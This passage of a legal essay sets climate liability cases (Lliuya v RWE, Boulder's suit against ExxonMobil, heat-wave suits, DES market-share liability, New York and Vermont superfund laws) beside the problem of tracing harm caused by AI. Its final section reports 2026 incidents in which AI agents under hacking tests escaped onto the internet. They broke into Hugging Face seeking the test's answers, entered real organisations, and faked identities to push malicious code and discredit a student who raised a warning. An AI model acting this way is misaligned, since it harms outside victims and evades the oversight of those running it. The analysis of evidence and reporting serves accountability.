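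The Essen court also objected that the emissions of all companies mix indistinguishably in the air. It relied on a 1987 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused to compensate a forest owner for damage from air pollution. The Hamm judges pointed out that the forest owner had sued the governments that licensed the polluters and had not named any polluter. Acid rain had done most of the damage, and where it fell depended on the wind. With carbon dioxide the route doesn't matter, so mixing helps the claimant because every emitter contributes and the only open question is how much.

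AI claimants cannot rely on this answer. A person injured after using three chatbots is in a position closer to the forest owner's and would have to show which replies contributed to the injury.

The Essen court's remaining objection was that one company's share was too small to count. German law requires a but-for link, and the conduct must also have raised the risk appreciably and in a way that was not wildly improbable. The Hamm court judged RWE's share by comparing it with those of other emitters. RWE ranked 23rd among the 81 largest, and its share was about a tenth of the biggest one. In 2013 the company released roughly as much carbon dioxide as 16 million average Germans. The judges used a similar comparison to answer the fear that everyone could now sue everyone, since an individual's contribution is far too small to create liability.

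This is a sensible way to keep motorists out of court. But if a thousand equally small companies had produced all the emissions, none would stand out, and it is unclear whether the victim could sue any of them. The comparison identifies the most prominent contributors to a harm, which is not quite the same as measuring how much each contributed.

RWE also argued that it could not have foreseen a flood in Peru. The judges found that a power company following the science could have recognized by the mid-1960s that rising emissions would warm the planet and melt glaciers. They cited Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide from 1958 and a 1965 report to the White House. They said a company of RWE's size must keep up with scientific conferences and the international literature. Even if the danger became foreseeable only in 1992, as RWE maintained, the company could still be liable for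 what it emitted afterwards.

### One percent in thirty years

After accepting that the claim could succeed if its facts were proven, the court examined the evidence, starting with the flood danger. Two of its judges travelled to Huaraz with the experts in May 2022, and the experts answered questions in Hamm in March 2025.

Lliuya had to prove that a flood seriously threatened his property within a foreseeable time. The judges set the outer limit at 30 years. He had proposed 100, the interval German law uses for mapping flood zones, but they replied that such maps do not reflect any individual owner's situation. They also doubted that anyone could forecast the lake's future beyond three decades, because a flood in 1941, an earthquake in 1970 and a landslide in 2003 had each changed the lake or its defences. They did not want a shorter period because a flood could destroy the house.

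The court's experts put the chance of a flood or mudslide reaching the property within 30 years at about 1 percent, or roughly once in 3,000 years. According to the court's press release, reproduced in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE*, if one did reach the house, the water would be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to endanger the structure.

Lliuya's experts were more worried. They expected a large mass of rock or ice to fall into the lake once every 100 to 1,000 years, a 3 to 26 percent chance over 30 years. Not every such fall would flood the house, so these figures are not directly comparable with the court's. They thought the main danger was that thawing permafrost would loosen the slopes. The court's experts left large rockfalls out of their calculation because none had occurred in 83 years and the surrounding rock was very stable.

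A record showing little activity is weak evidence about slopes that have only recently begun to thaw. The court's experts had partly addressed this problem, because they had modelled ice avalanches of up to 3 million cubic metres, which weigh as much as 2 million cubic metres of rock, although rock moves differently.

Lliuya also wanted the court to multiply the risk by a "climate factor" of 2 to 4, to allow for further warming. The judges thought the experts had already considered climate change. They also found that even the multiplied risk would be too low, at less than 5 percent, Columbia Law School reports. In January 2024, Lliuya tried to add the danger from two other lakes, but the judges ruled that this came too late.

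Since the house was not in serious danger, the court had no reason to ask who was responsible. It never heard evidence on how much RWE had warmed the planet or how much that warming had melted the glacier.

### What the judges decided and what they assumed

| Proposition | What the judges did with it |
|---|---|
| A large emitter can owe a distant owner a share of protection costs | Accepted it as law |
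| Official permits do not remove that liability | Accepted it as law |
| A power company could foresee the effects of its emissions from the mid-1960s | Found it as fact, from public knowledge |
| RWE produced 0.38 percent of industrial carbon dioxide emissions | Assumed it |
| Human-caused warming shrank this glacier and raised the danger | Assumed it |
| RWE's emissions made the danger appreciably greater | Assumed the facts, and held that such a share is large enough |
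| The share would still be large enough if the count began in the 1980s or in 1992 | Left it open |
| The owner must subtract the flood risk that would exist without climate change | Left it open |
| A flood seriously threatens Lliuya's house | Rejected it after hearing experts |

Whether to subtract the natural risk matters for any later case. An earthquake could send ice into the lake even in an unchanged climate. If half of a 10 percent flood risk would exist anyway, an emitter could fairly argue that its share of world emissions applies only to the other half. A court would then need the fraction of attributable risk for that one lake, which is much harder to estimate than the emitter's share.

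Lliuya submitted a 2021 study by Stuart-Smith and colleagues to support his claim that human activity had caused about 95 percent of the warming around Huaraz and that this warming had driven most of the glacier's retreat. RWE blamed other factors, including local soot and the El Niño weather pattern, and said that climate models could not prove one emitter's effect on one glacier. The judges did not test or rule on any of these claims. Cornerstone Barristers' *Principle of Corporate Climate Responsibility for Climate Damages Established* predicts that the "acceptance of climate attribution science" in the case will be influential, but the court accepted only that such proof is possible.

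### How much depends on German property law

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets an owner require a "disturber" to end an interference with property or prevent an imminent one. An owner who ends or prevents the interference themselves can reclaim the cost. The disturber must pay regardless of fault, as CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains. RWE had permits for its power stations and certificates for its emissions, but the judges held that liability requires the result to be unlawful, not the conduct, so they never asked whether RWE had breached a duty of care. A negligence claim in California or England would depend on that question, so the ruling offers little help with it.

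RWE even lost one of its defences because Lliuya lived so far from its power stations. German landowners must sometimes tolerate pollution that is customary in their area, in return for compensation. RWE argued that someone far away should have to tolerate at least as much. The judges rejected this because Lliuya was not a neighbour, had no practical opportunity to object when the authorities licensed the power stations, and would get no compensation under RWE's reading.

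The court's reasoning also depends on there being few actors between the company and the harm. RWE's subsidiaries burned the coal themselves, and the court attributed their emissions to the parent company because it controlled them by contract. The judges saw an almost linear physical process from the chimney to the lake, in which no third party intervened. Chevron's customers burn most of its fuel, and an AI developer's users write the instructions, so neither company fits that description. But the judges added that an indirect disturber would also be responsible if it had set the danger in motion, could control it and profited from it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers might meet all three conditions, but one that has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, no longer controls what happens to it.

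Other German courts do not have to follow the Hamm ruling. Ashurst's *Greenwatch* notes that higher courts in Munich and Stuttgart have dismissed climate claims against carmakers, holding that companies that obey the rules do not act unlawfully and that climate protection is a task for legislators. Those claimants relied on personal rights, not property, and wanted the companies to cut emissions. The Hamm judges considered this difference important because Lliuya wanted money for protection, not a ban on a lawful business.

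The judges did not need their views on liability to dismiss the claim. The Federal Court of Justice will not review those views in this case because the judges did not allow an appeal and the sum in dispute was too small for Lliuya to challenge that decision, according to the law firm Linklaters.

### The claims that followed

The most direct successor to Lliuya's lawsuit might come from a neighbour. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that his house stands somewhat higher than its surroundings and that his lawyer has said she may represent a neighbour. A neighbour on lower ground could make the same legal argument with stronger facts, and might be the first to get a court to examine RWE's contribution.

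Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have sued the cement maker Holcim in Switzerland over rising seas. Their case was pending when the Hamm court ruled. They attribute 0.42 percent of emissions to Holcim. They want compensation and a contribution to flood protection, as Lliuya did, but they also want Holcim to cut its emissions. Their claim for past losses will raise the but-for problem that Lliuya avoided by suing over a future flood. Newer claims target Shell over a typhoon in the Philippines, and RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials over floods in Pakistan.

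*Milieudefensie v Shell*, an older Dutch case sometimes mentioned alongside these, concerns future emissions rather than damages. In 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected Shell's argument that obeying existing legislation was enough, but refused the specific order the claimants wanted. Columbia Law School notes that Dutch judges in the case used attribution science and carbon budgets to assess Shell's duty of care. They did not have to calculate Shell's share of anyone's loss.

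The Hamm court has another climate appeal to decide. A German farmer named Allhoff-Cramer wants Volkswagen to stop climate-damaging activities, above all selling cars with combustion engines. A lower court dismissed the claim in February 2023, and the appeal was still under way in November 2025, according to Greenpeace (2025), which campaigns on the issue. Allhoff-Cramer also relies on section 1004 but seeks no damages, so the judges could decide the case without calculating Volkswagen's share of any loss. They will still have to consider a manufacturer whose customers produce most of the emissions.

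The court in Hamm heard evidence about ice, rock and water in Lliuya's case. When it ruled in May 2025, the environmental group Germanwatch, which had supported Lliuya, said that no other lawsuit over a company's liability for climate risks had reached the evidence stage.

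## American climate suits and climate superfund laws

State and local governments in the United States have been suing oil companies over the costs of climate change for nine years. By September 2026 none of their cases had reached trial, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). Lawyers have spent much of that time arguing over which court should hear the claims and whether state law can apply to them. Vermont and New York have passed laws that charge the companies without a trial on causation, but federal judges have blocked New York's.

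### Boulder's claim and the question of which law applies

In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, an oil company with a refinery in the state. The plaintiffs allege that the companies hid what they knew about climate change while continuing to sell fuel, and that Boulder has suffered wildfires and extreme weather as a result. Their claims include nuisance (interference with public rights or with the use of land), trespass, unjust enrichment and civil conspiracy.

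In June 2024 a Colorado trial judge rejected the companies' argument that Boulder had not adequately alleged causation, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The judge took the allegations as true, as at the first stage of Lliuya's case, and Boulder still has to prove them.

Since then the parties have argued about preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in May 2025, 5–2. The majority reasoned that Boulder sought damages from companies that produce and sell fuel and did not ask any polluter to cut emissions, so the federal Clean Air Act did not preempt its claims. The majority expressed no opinion on whether the claims would succeed.

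The companies then went to the US Supreme Court, which took up two questions, according to SCOTUSblog. One is whether federal law precludes state-law claims for injuries from the effects of worldwide greenhouse gas emissions. The other is whether the Court has jurisdiction while the case is still pending in state court. The justices can answer both without deciding whether ExxonMobil's emissions made any fire in Boulder worse. If the companies win on preemption, the suit ends regardless of how strong the science is. If Boulder wins, the case returns to the Colorado courts, where Boulder must still prove its entire case on causation.

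At the argument on 5 October 2026, the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, said that both the Clean Air Act and the structure of the Constitution bar such suits. The Trump administration supported the companies. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case was about deception by producers. He compared it to someone in California releasing a computer virus that does damage in Colorado, and said nobody has ever thought that only federal law could provide a remedy for that (ABC News, *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*, 2026).

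The constitutional argument met resistance. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that Justice Elena Kagan asked what text or precedent supported it, and that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said a bar on reaching conduct in other states seemed "very close to a causation test". Jackson meant that a state court could resolve the question by finding facts. Her remark was a brief part of almost two hours of argument, but it was the closest the justices came to discussing proof.

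Boulder had more trouble with the Court's earlier rulings that pollution crossing state lines is a federal matter. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called them a "wall of precedent". A majority appeared sceptical of Boulder's position, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026). Kagan, however, likened the suit to those against tobacco and opioid companies. Shanmugam answered that those claimants were more specific about the harm, and that their cases did not involve air or water pollution. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now disclaims authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and wondered whether this meant "nobody can sue at all".

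Which argument prevails matters to AI developers. Precedents about air and water pollution would help them little, but a general rule that states cannot award damages for conduct outside their borders would be far more useful to a California company whose system injures someone in Ohio.

Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so Boulder needs only four of the eight remaining votes. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place and send the case back to the state courts. A finding that the Supreme Court lacks jurisdiction would do the same, and both Justice Clarence Thomas and the Court's liberals raised that possibility. The justices had not ruled by early December 2026 but will probably rule by the end of June 2027. State courts are already divided. Maryland's Supreme Court has upheld the dismissal of several municipalities' suits, according to the Climate Litigation Database's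 entry on *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Moore*.

### Two suits over one heat wave

The June 2021 heat wave killed 69 people in Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon. Two years later the county sued ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and other fuel companies, along with trade groups and the consultancy McKinsey. The county is seeking more than $51 billion, nearly all of it to prepare for future heat.

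The county alleges that the combined emissions from the defendants' products were a substantial factor in the heat wave, and that the companies' deception sustained sales of those products. The companies moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to Oregon's courts in 2024. The parties have come closest to testing the science in their dispute over Chevron's motion to strike the attribution studies.

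Juliana Leon, 65, died of overheating in her car in Seattle on 28 June 2021, when the temperature reached 42°C. She was on her way home from a medical appointment. In May 2025 her daughter Misti sued ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and other companies in a Washington state court. *Leon v. ExxonMobil* is the first American lawsuit to claim that oil companies are liable for an individual's death from climate change. She alleges wrongful death, failure to warn about a dangerous product, and public nuisance. Her case has not reached a jury either.

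Leon can draw on strong evidence that warming made such heat far more likely, but it is harder for her to show that a particular company made the difference. If the largest producer's emissions added 0.04°C, as they did to the average heat wave, Seattle would still have reached 41.96°C without them, and a sick woman in a hot car would have been in almost exactly the same danger. The but-for test therefore fails against each defendant alone. Lliuya avoided this problem by suing before any flood.

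Washington courts relax the but-for test in some cases. In *Daugert v. Pappas* (1985), the state's Supreme Court listed situations in which the substantial factor test is appropriate. The classic example is two fires that would each have burned down the same house. But the list also includes a person who throws a lighted match into a forest fire, whose contribution is certain but insignificant. The oil companies will argue that their contributions were likewise insignificant. Leon's best reply is to treat the defendants as a group and emphasize what they knew, although grouping them increases the total contribution without explaining why each company should be liable for the others' shares.

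Her failure-to-warn claim also needs an estimate of how much less fuel people would have burned if the companies had told the truth, which the attribution studies do not provide.

Saad's 2023 review of American climate tort suits, *Attribution for Climate Torts*, found that the complaints lagged behind the available science. Rhode Island, for example, alleged in 2018 that 21 companies were together responsible for almost 15 percent of the carbon dioxide emitted between 1965 and 2015. According to Saad, the complaints lagged because many damages claims had not reached the merits and consumer protection claims do not need attribution.

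Saad expects judges to accept the newer methods because they resemble epidemiology, which courts have admitted in cases about toxic products since the 1970s. Both estimate how much a cause raises the probability of an outcome. But epidemiologists can compare smokers with people who never smoked, while climate scientists can't observe an Earth without the emissions. They have to simulate one, and a defendant can challenge the simulation.

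### Held v. Montana

An American court has heard climate science at a full trial, but the defendant was a state rather than a company. In 2020, 16 young people sued Montana over a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. The claimants said the law violated the state constitution's guarantee of a "clean and healthful environment".

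Judge Kathy Seeley heard the case without a jury in June 2023. Scientists explained how emissions warm the planet and how warming was affecting Montana's glaciers, rivers and forests. Doctors testified about the effects of smoke, heat and distress on children. The state did not call the climate scientist it had hired, and Seeley gave no weight to the economist it did call. She found that Montana's emissions were a substantial factor in harm to the environment and to the claimants, and struck down the law. The state's Supreme Court upheld her decision by six votes to one in December 2024, noting that the evidence of harm was undisputed.

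The claimants had asked for a declaration that the law was unconstitutional and an order to stop officials from applying it, but not for damages. Seeley therefore did not have to calculate Montana's share of global warming or decide how much of anyone's asthma came from Montana coal. It was enough that the state's emissions contributed. Montana objected that its contribution was too small to matter to the world's climate, but the courts did not accept that this excused violating a constitutional right. The same objection would be stronger from an oil company in a damages case, because the size of the company's contribution helps determine how much it owes. The company would also have far more reason than Montana had to cross-examine the scientists.

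### Paying by market share

Litigation over the drug DES gives courts a precedent for making several companies pay for one harm without knowing which of them caused it. Doctors gave this synthetic hormone to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug. By the time one daughter, Judith Sindell, fell ill, she could not establish which company had made her mother's pills, so she could not meet the legal requirement to identify the manufacturer.

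In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let Sindell's claim proceed although she could not identify which company had made the drug, DES. Such a claim can proceed only if the claimant is unable, through no fault of her own, to identify the maker. The companies must also have made the drug to the same formula, and those she sues must together have sold a substantial share of it. Each company then pays in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that caused the harm. One company got out of the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court made clear that liability is several, meaning that each company owes only its own share.

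Suppose a court sets a daughter's damages at $1 million. She has sued companies A, B and C, which sold 40, 25 and 10 percent of the DES in the relevant market, so they pay $400,000, $250,000 and $100,000. The other makers have gone out of business, and she bears the remaining $250,000. If C proves that it was not yet selling DES when her mother was pregnant, it pays nothing. A court might then recalculate the market without C, which would raise A's payment to 40/90 of the damages, or about $444,000, and B's to about $278,000.

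This division is wrong in almost every individual case, because usually only one company made the pills that did the damage, but each company pays about the right total across many cases. If 1,000 daughters each win $1 million and company A made 40 percent of the pills, A probably injured about 400 of them and ought to pay $400 million. Under market share liability, it pays $400,000 to each of the 1,000, which is the same total.

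Dividing liability by market share works only if every company's product is equally dangerous. Suppose two companies each have half the market, but one company's pills injure 30 people and the other's injure 10. Each would pay for 20 injuries, so the more careful company would pay for ten that its competitor caused. Competing chatbots have this problem because two models can respond very differently to the same suicidal message, so a developer's market share would be a poor measure of its share of the harm.

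For this reason, courts have often refused to extend the rule. Ohio's Supreme Court rejected it for asbestos in *Goldman v. Johns-Manville* (1987), because products contained different kinds and amounts of the mineral. Pennsylvania's rejected it for lead paint in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997). The body absorbed some of the pigments more readily than others, and the paint could have been applied at any time in about a century, during which companies had entered and left the market. The Supreme Courts of Missouri, Iowa and Illinois declined to adopt the rule even for DES, and the Illinois judges doubted that anyone could reconstruct the market shares reliably.

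New York's highest court went further than California's. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), it set each company's liability by its share of the national market, and held a company liable even if it proved that it had not made the pills the claimant's mother took. The court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public rather than on the injury to that claimant.

### Applying it to the climate

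Greenhouse gases meet the interchangeability requirement better than any drug, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage no matter who sold the fuel. Dana, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues in *Corporate Liability for Climate Change Adaptation Costs* (2024) that courts could therefore adapt market share liability to get past the but-for test. Each company would pay only for its own share of the relevant emissions, even if most of the cost then went unpaid. Dana considers joint and several liability untenable here because a company responsible for 3 percent of emissions could have to pay for the other 97 percent as well.

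Dana's main difficulty is deciding which emissions count. Selling oil was not wrongful in itself in 1920, and a court would want to know why the producers should pay rather than the customers who burned the fuel. Dana's answer builds on earlier nuisance cases, in which judges held manufacturers liable for concealing or lying about dangers they knew their products posed. Liability would begin when a company started to act wrongfully and end if it stopped. The start date may differ between companies, and a judge might also want to charge the worst deceivers more.

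New York City has a plan to protect lower Manhattan from rising seas that Dana prices at $7 billion. If a company produced 3 percent of the world's emissions during the years in which it acted wrongfully, and those years account for 60 percent of the emissions behind the sea-level rise, its correct share of the cost is 3 percent of 60 percent, or $126 million. Applying 3 percent to the whole cost would give $210 million, which would include damage from other years' emissions. If the city would have needed half of the protection anyway because of ordinary storms, the correct share falls to $63 million.

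Some warming comes from farming and deforestation, so fossil fuel companies' share of fuel sales would overstate their share of the problem. A court would also have to decide whether to treat old and new emissions as equally harmful. Climate scientists can answer these questions at least roughly.

A more basic objection is that the oil companies are in a different position from the DES companies. One of the DES makers had produced the pills that injured Sindell, and she had to sue enough of them to make it likely that the right one was included. In 1985 California's Supreme Court held that suing a company with 10 percent of the market was not enough. The 21 companies Rhode Island sued accounted for less than 15 percent of emissions, and most of the warming would have happened without them. Under Dana's proposal, judges would therefore have to go further than the court did in *Sindell* and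 accept partial responsibility as a reason for partial payment. That seems fair when the contributions add up, as emissions nearly do. But it would still change the law of causation, and courts that refused to make a smaller change for DES are unlikely to make this one.

Dana sees some value in the theory even if no court ever awards money under it. A judge who sees a workable way to divide the damages may be more willing to let a case proceed to discovery, where each side must hand over documents.

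### Charging by the tonne in New York and Vermont

Legislators can divide the cost themselves. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste sites, often regardless of fault. In 2024 Vermont and then New York passed climate versions of this law. Both acts cover companies whose fuel produced more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over a set period, 1995 to 2024 in Vermont and 2000 to 2024 in New York. Officials calculate each company's emissions from how much fuel it extracted or refined, much as the compilers of the Carbon Majors ledger do.

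New York's legislature fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years. A company's charge is

$75 billion × (the company's emissions ÷ the emissions of all liable companies).

If a company's fuel produced 6 billion tonnes and all the liable companies' fuel produced 200 billion, the company would owe 3 percent of the $75 billion, which is $2.25 billion, or $90 million a year. If its share were instead calculated from world fossil fuel emissions over the period, and those were 800 billion tonnes, it would owe 0.75 percent, or $562.5 million. New York in effect charges the large producers for the small producers' portion, but the legislature expected the state's total climate costs to be several times higher than $75 billion.

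Vermont's legislature left the total open and told the state treasurer to work out what the emissions had cost Vermont. The treasurer therefore still has to trace the path from greenhouse gases to local losses, but only once for the whole state, instead of rival experts doing it in front of a jury for each defendant. Neither state has to prove that a particular company's fuel caused a particular flood. Each uses production records to identify the responsible companies and divide the costs among them, and its legislature has settled causation in advance.

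Twenty-two states and several industry groups challenged New York's act, according to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for them. Holland & Knight (2026) report that she found no material difference between the act and the claims New York City lost against oil companies in 2021. She held that the Clean Air Act does not authorize a state to impose such liability for emissions from outside its borders, and that charging foreign producers would also intrude on federal control of foreign affairs.

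The EPA's retreat from regulating greenhouse gases did not help the state. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) explains that Sannes based preemption on the statute Congress passed, not on how the agency used it. She did not rule on the challengers' other constitutional arguments.

On 23 September a second federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, reached the same result in a suit by the federal government and permanently barred New York from enforcing the act. The state had been due to send its first bills by June 2028. Castel did not question that New York faces real costs from climate change (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). Both rulings still stood on 8 November (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*).

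Vermont maintains that its act recovers costs and does not regulate emissions. Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard the challenges in March 2026 and promised to rule as soon as possible, according to WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026). The case was still pending in September. Vermont belongs to the same federal circuit as New York, so the 2021 decision binds Lanthier too. That precedent will lose much of its force if the Supreme Court holds in Boulder's case that federal law does not bar state climate claims, but it will remain in place if the justices find only that they lack jurisdiction.

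## AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

Someone harmed by an AI system may not know whose system it was, a fact that oil companies do not dispute about their oil in the climate cases, though they dispute almost everything else. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its production systems. The pattern of more than 17,000 logged hostile actions suggested that the intruder was a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. But the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, left open whether the agents ran on a commercial model or an open-weight one.

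Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models being tested had also targeted real organisations.

### How OpenAI learned that it was the intruder

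Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched any of OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool inside OpenAI flagged agents interfering with the company's own infrastructure. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

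This is good evidence of identity, because each company collected its half before it knew about the other's. A jury could follow it without a theory of how models behave. Getting it also took some luck, because the activity that set off the alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might not have started looking that week. Hugging Face would still have had the server name, but it is unclear how soon that would have led it to OpenAI.

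Hugging Face itself later reconstructed much of the attack. While driving the agents out, it recovered some of their logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company matched these actions to its own platform records. The logs included answers submitted to the hacking test, which helped show the agents' goal. Filters on commercial models had blocked its requests for help with the first analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

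Other facts could come only from OpenAI's own account. It said that an unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, a smaller part, and that nobody had intended the attack. OpenAI was also the only source for the history of earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after the announcement, neither company had published the exact date of the break-in.

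OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike also checked findings, but OpenAI's report describes it as assisting OpenAI's lawyers. American companies often hire investigators that way, partly so they can withhold the results from opponents in court, though judges do not always let them.

### Victims who had noticed nothing

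OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day staff had found that models had entered the systems of three real organisations across six runs, the earliest in April. The models were meant to attack fictional targets in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing firm, and had been told that everything they encountered was simulated. In the most serious case, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

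Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the break-in. In one of the three incidents, a public software registry detected and removed a malicious package after about an hour, but the agent had opened its account with a free email address that didn't identify anyone. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the incidents, the victims would probably never have known that they had been attacked or whom to sue.

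Developers can also stay silent long enough for evidence to be lost. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found this in mid-August while reviewing older tests. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a general inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). By then, an agency that kept its logs for only two months would have had no records of its own to check OpenAI's account against.

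Irregular's tests may also have led models from two developers to break into the same website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had told it on 29 July, the week before, that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website because the site's name matched that of a fictional target. Anthropic describes the same kind of coincidence in one of its three incidents. Neither company names the site. If it was the same one, its owner would need Irregular's records to separate the damage done by each developer's model.

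### Two developers' models in one government test

AISI tests advanced models for the British government. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it.

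Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, saw that the code was dangerous and warned the project's maintainer, and the agent used another fake account to try to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The accounts behind the code belonged to invented people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

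In this case the developers and the deployer were different organisations. AISI ran the models and wrote the instructions. Anthropic had built the model responsible for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI the model responsible for the other two. AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, so a victim who went to OpenAI before then would have been asking the wrong organisation.

Tracing an account could also have misled the victim. In one of its two actions, OpenAI's model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Anyone who traced that token to its origin would have blamed the wrong company.

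The figures are also relevant to whether a court could divide liability by market share, as California did for the makers of DES. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The numbers are small, and the runs were not fully independent because agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Still, the results give no reason to treat the two products as equally dangerous.

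### Records that could name the source

| Record | What an outsider could learn | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account and model-version logs | Who ran which model, and when | Developers and testing firms hold them; a victim needs their cooperation or a court order |
| Logs recovered from machines an agent used | Its commands, and sometimes the model | They exist only if the intruder leaves them behind |
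| Signed requests | Which company's agent contacted a website | The technique exists, but its use is voluntary |
| Agent identifiers | Which individual agent acted, and who answers for it | Mostly proposals |
| Incident reports to a regulator | That something went wrong, and the developer's explanation | California and the European Union require some; the duties are narrow |

A company signs a request by attaching a cryptographic code that only it can produce and any website can check. OpenAI introduced such signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. An agent identifier would add a label for the particular agent, tied to a responsible person or firm, so a victim could ask about one run instead of searching all of a company's traffic.

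Both would help most with agents that make mistakes while working normally. They would have done much less in July, because the agents at Hugging Face worked through someone else's machine and the one at AISI used invented people and an anonymity network. Websites can tell who sent a request if it has a valid signature, but they learn very little from a missing signature unless they turn away all unsigned traffic.

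Recovered logs are more useful when the intruder hides. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a separate campaign against at least 14 companies. The firm OpenAnalysis worked out from recovered files that the attacker had relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude and had also used OpenAI's Codex. A careful attacker can delete such files, or alter them to implicate someone else. A court would want them to match records the attacker never controlled, as the recovered files at Hugging Face did.

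Reporting duties only partly address the problem of victims who never find out. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so stolen credentials at Hugging Face probably would not qualify. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but this does not necessarily inform victims either.

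Public incident registers do not fill the gap. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), relies on a news article about what Anthropic had disclosed.

When a company discloses an incident, American rules of evidence generally let a claimant use its statements against it in court, which gives companies a reason to say less. The rules generally don't let a claimant use the company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent before. The Carbon Majors ledger also depends on what companies report about themselves, but oil producers have to file production figures every year whether or not anyone has been hurt. A victim of an AI agent would be much better off if a rule required the developer to preserve the logs and, within days, notify the organisation its agent had entered.

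### Intent, knowledge and carelessness

When OpenAI tests its own model on its own machines, it is the developer, the deployer and the user, so most of the argument about which of them should pay does not arise. What the company intended or knew is still in question.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' actions would probably have broken this law if a human had carried them out, but nobody directed the agents to do so. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same problem for OpenAI and Anthropic.

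Schneier asks how the case differs from that of the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and that spread out of control. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but not the damage. Morris designed the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI told its models to attack test targets. The precedent does not cover OpenAI's conduct unless a court treats an agent's purpose as the company's own. Victims can also sue under the Act, but it expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software.

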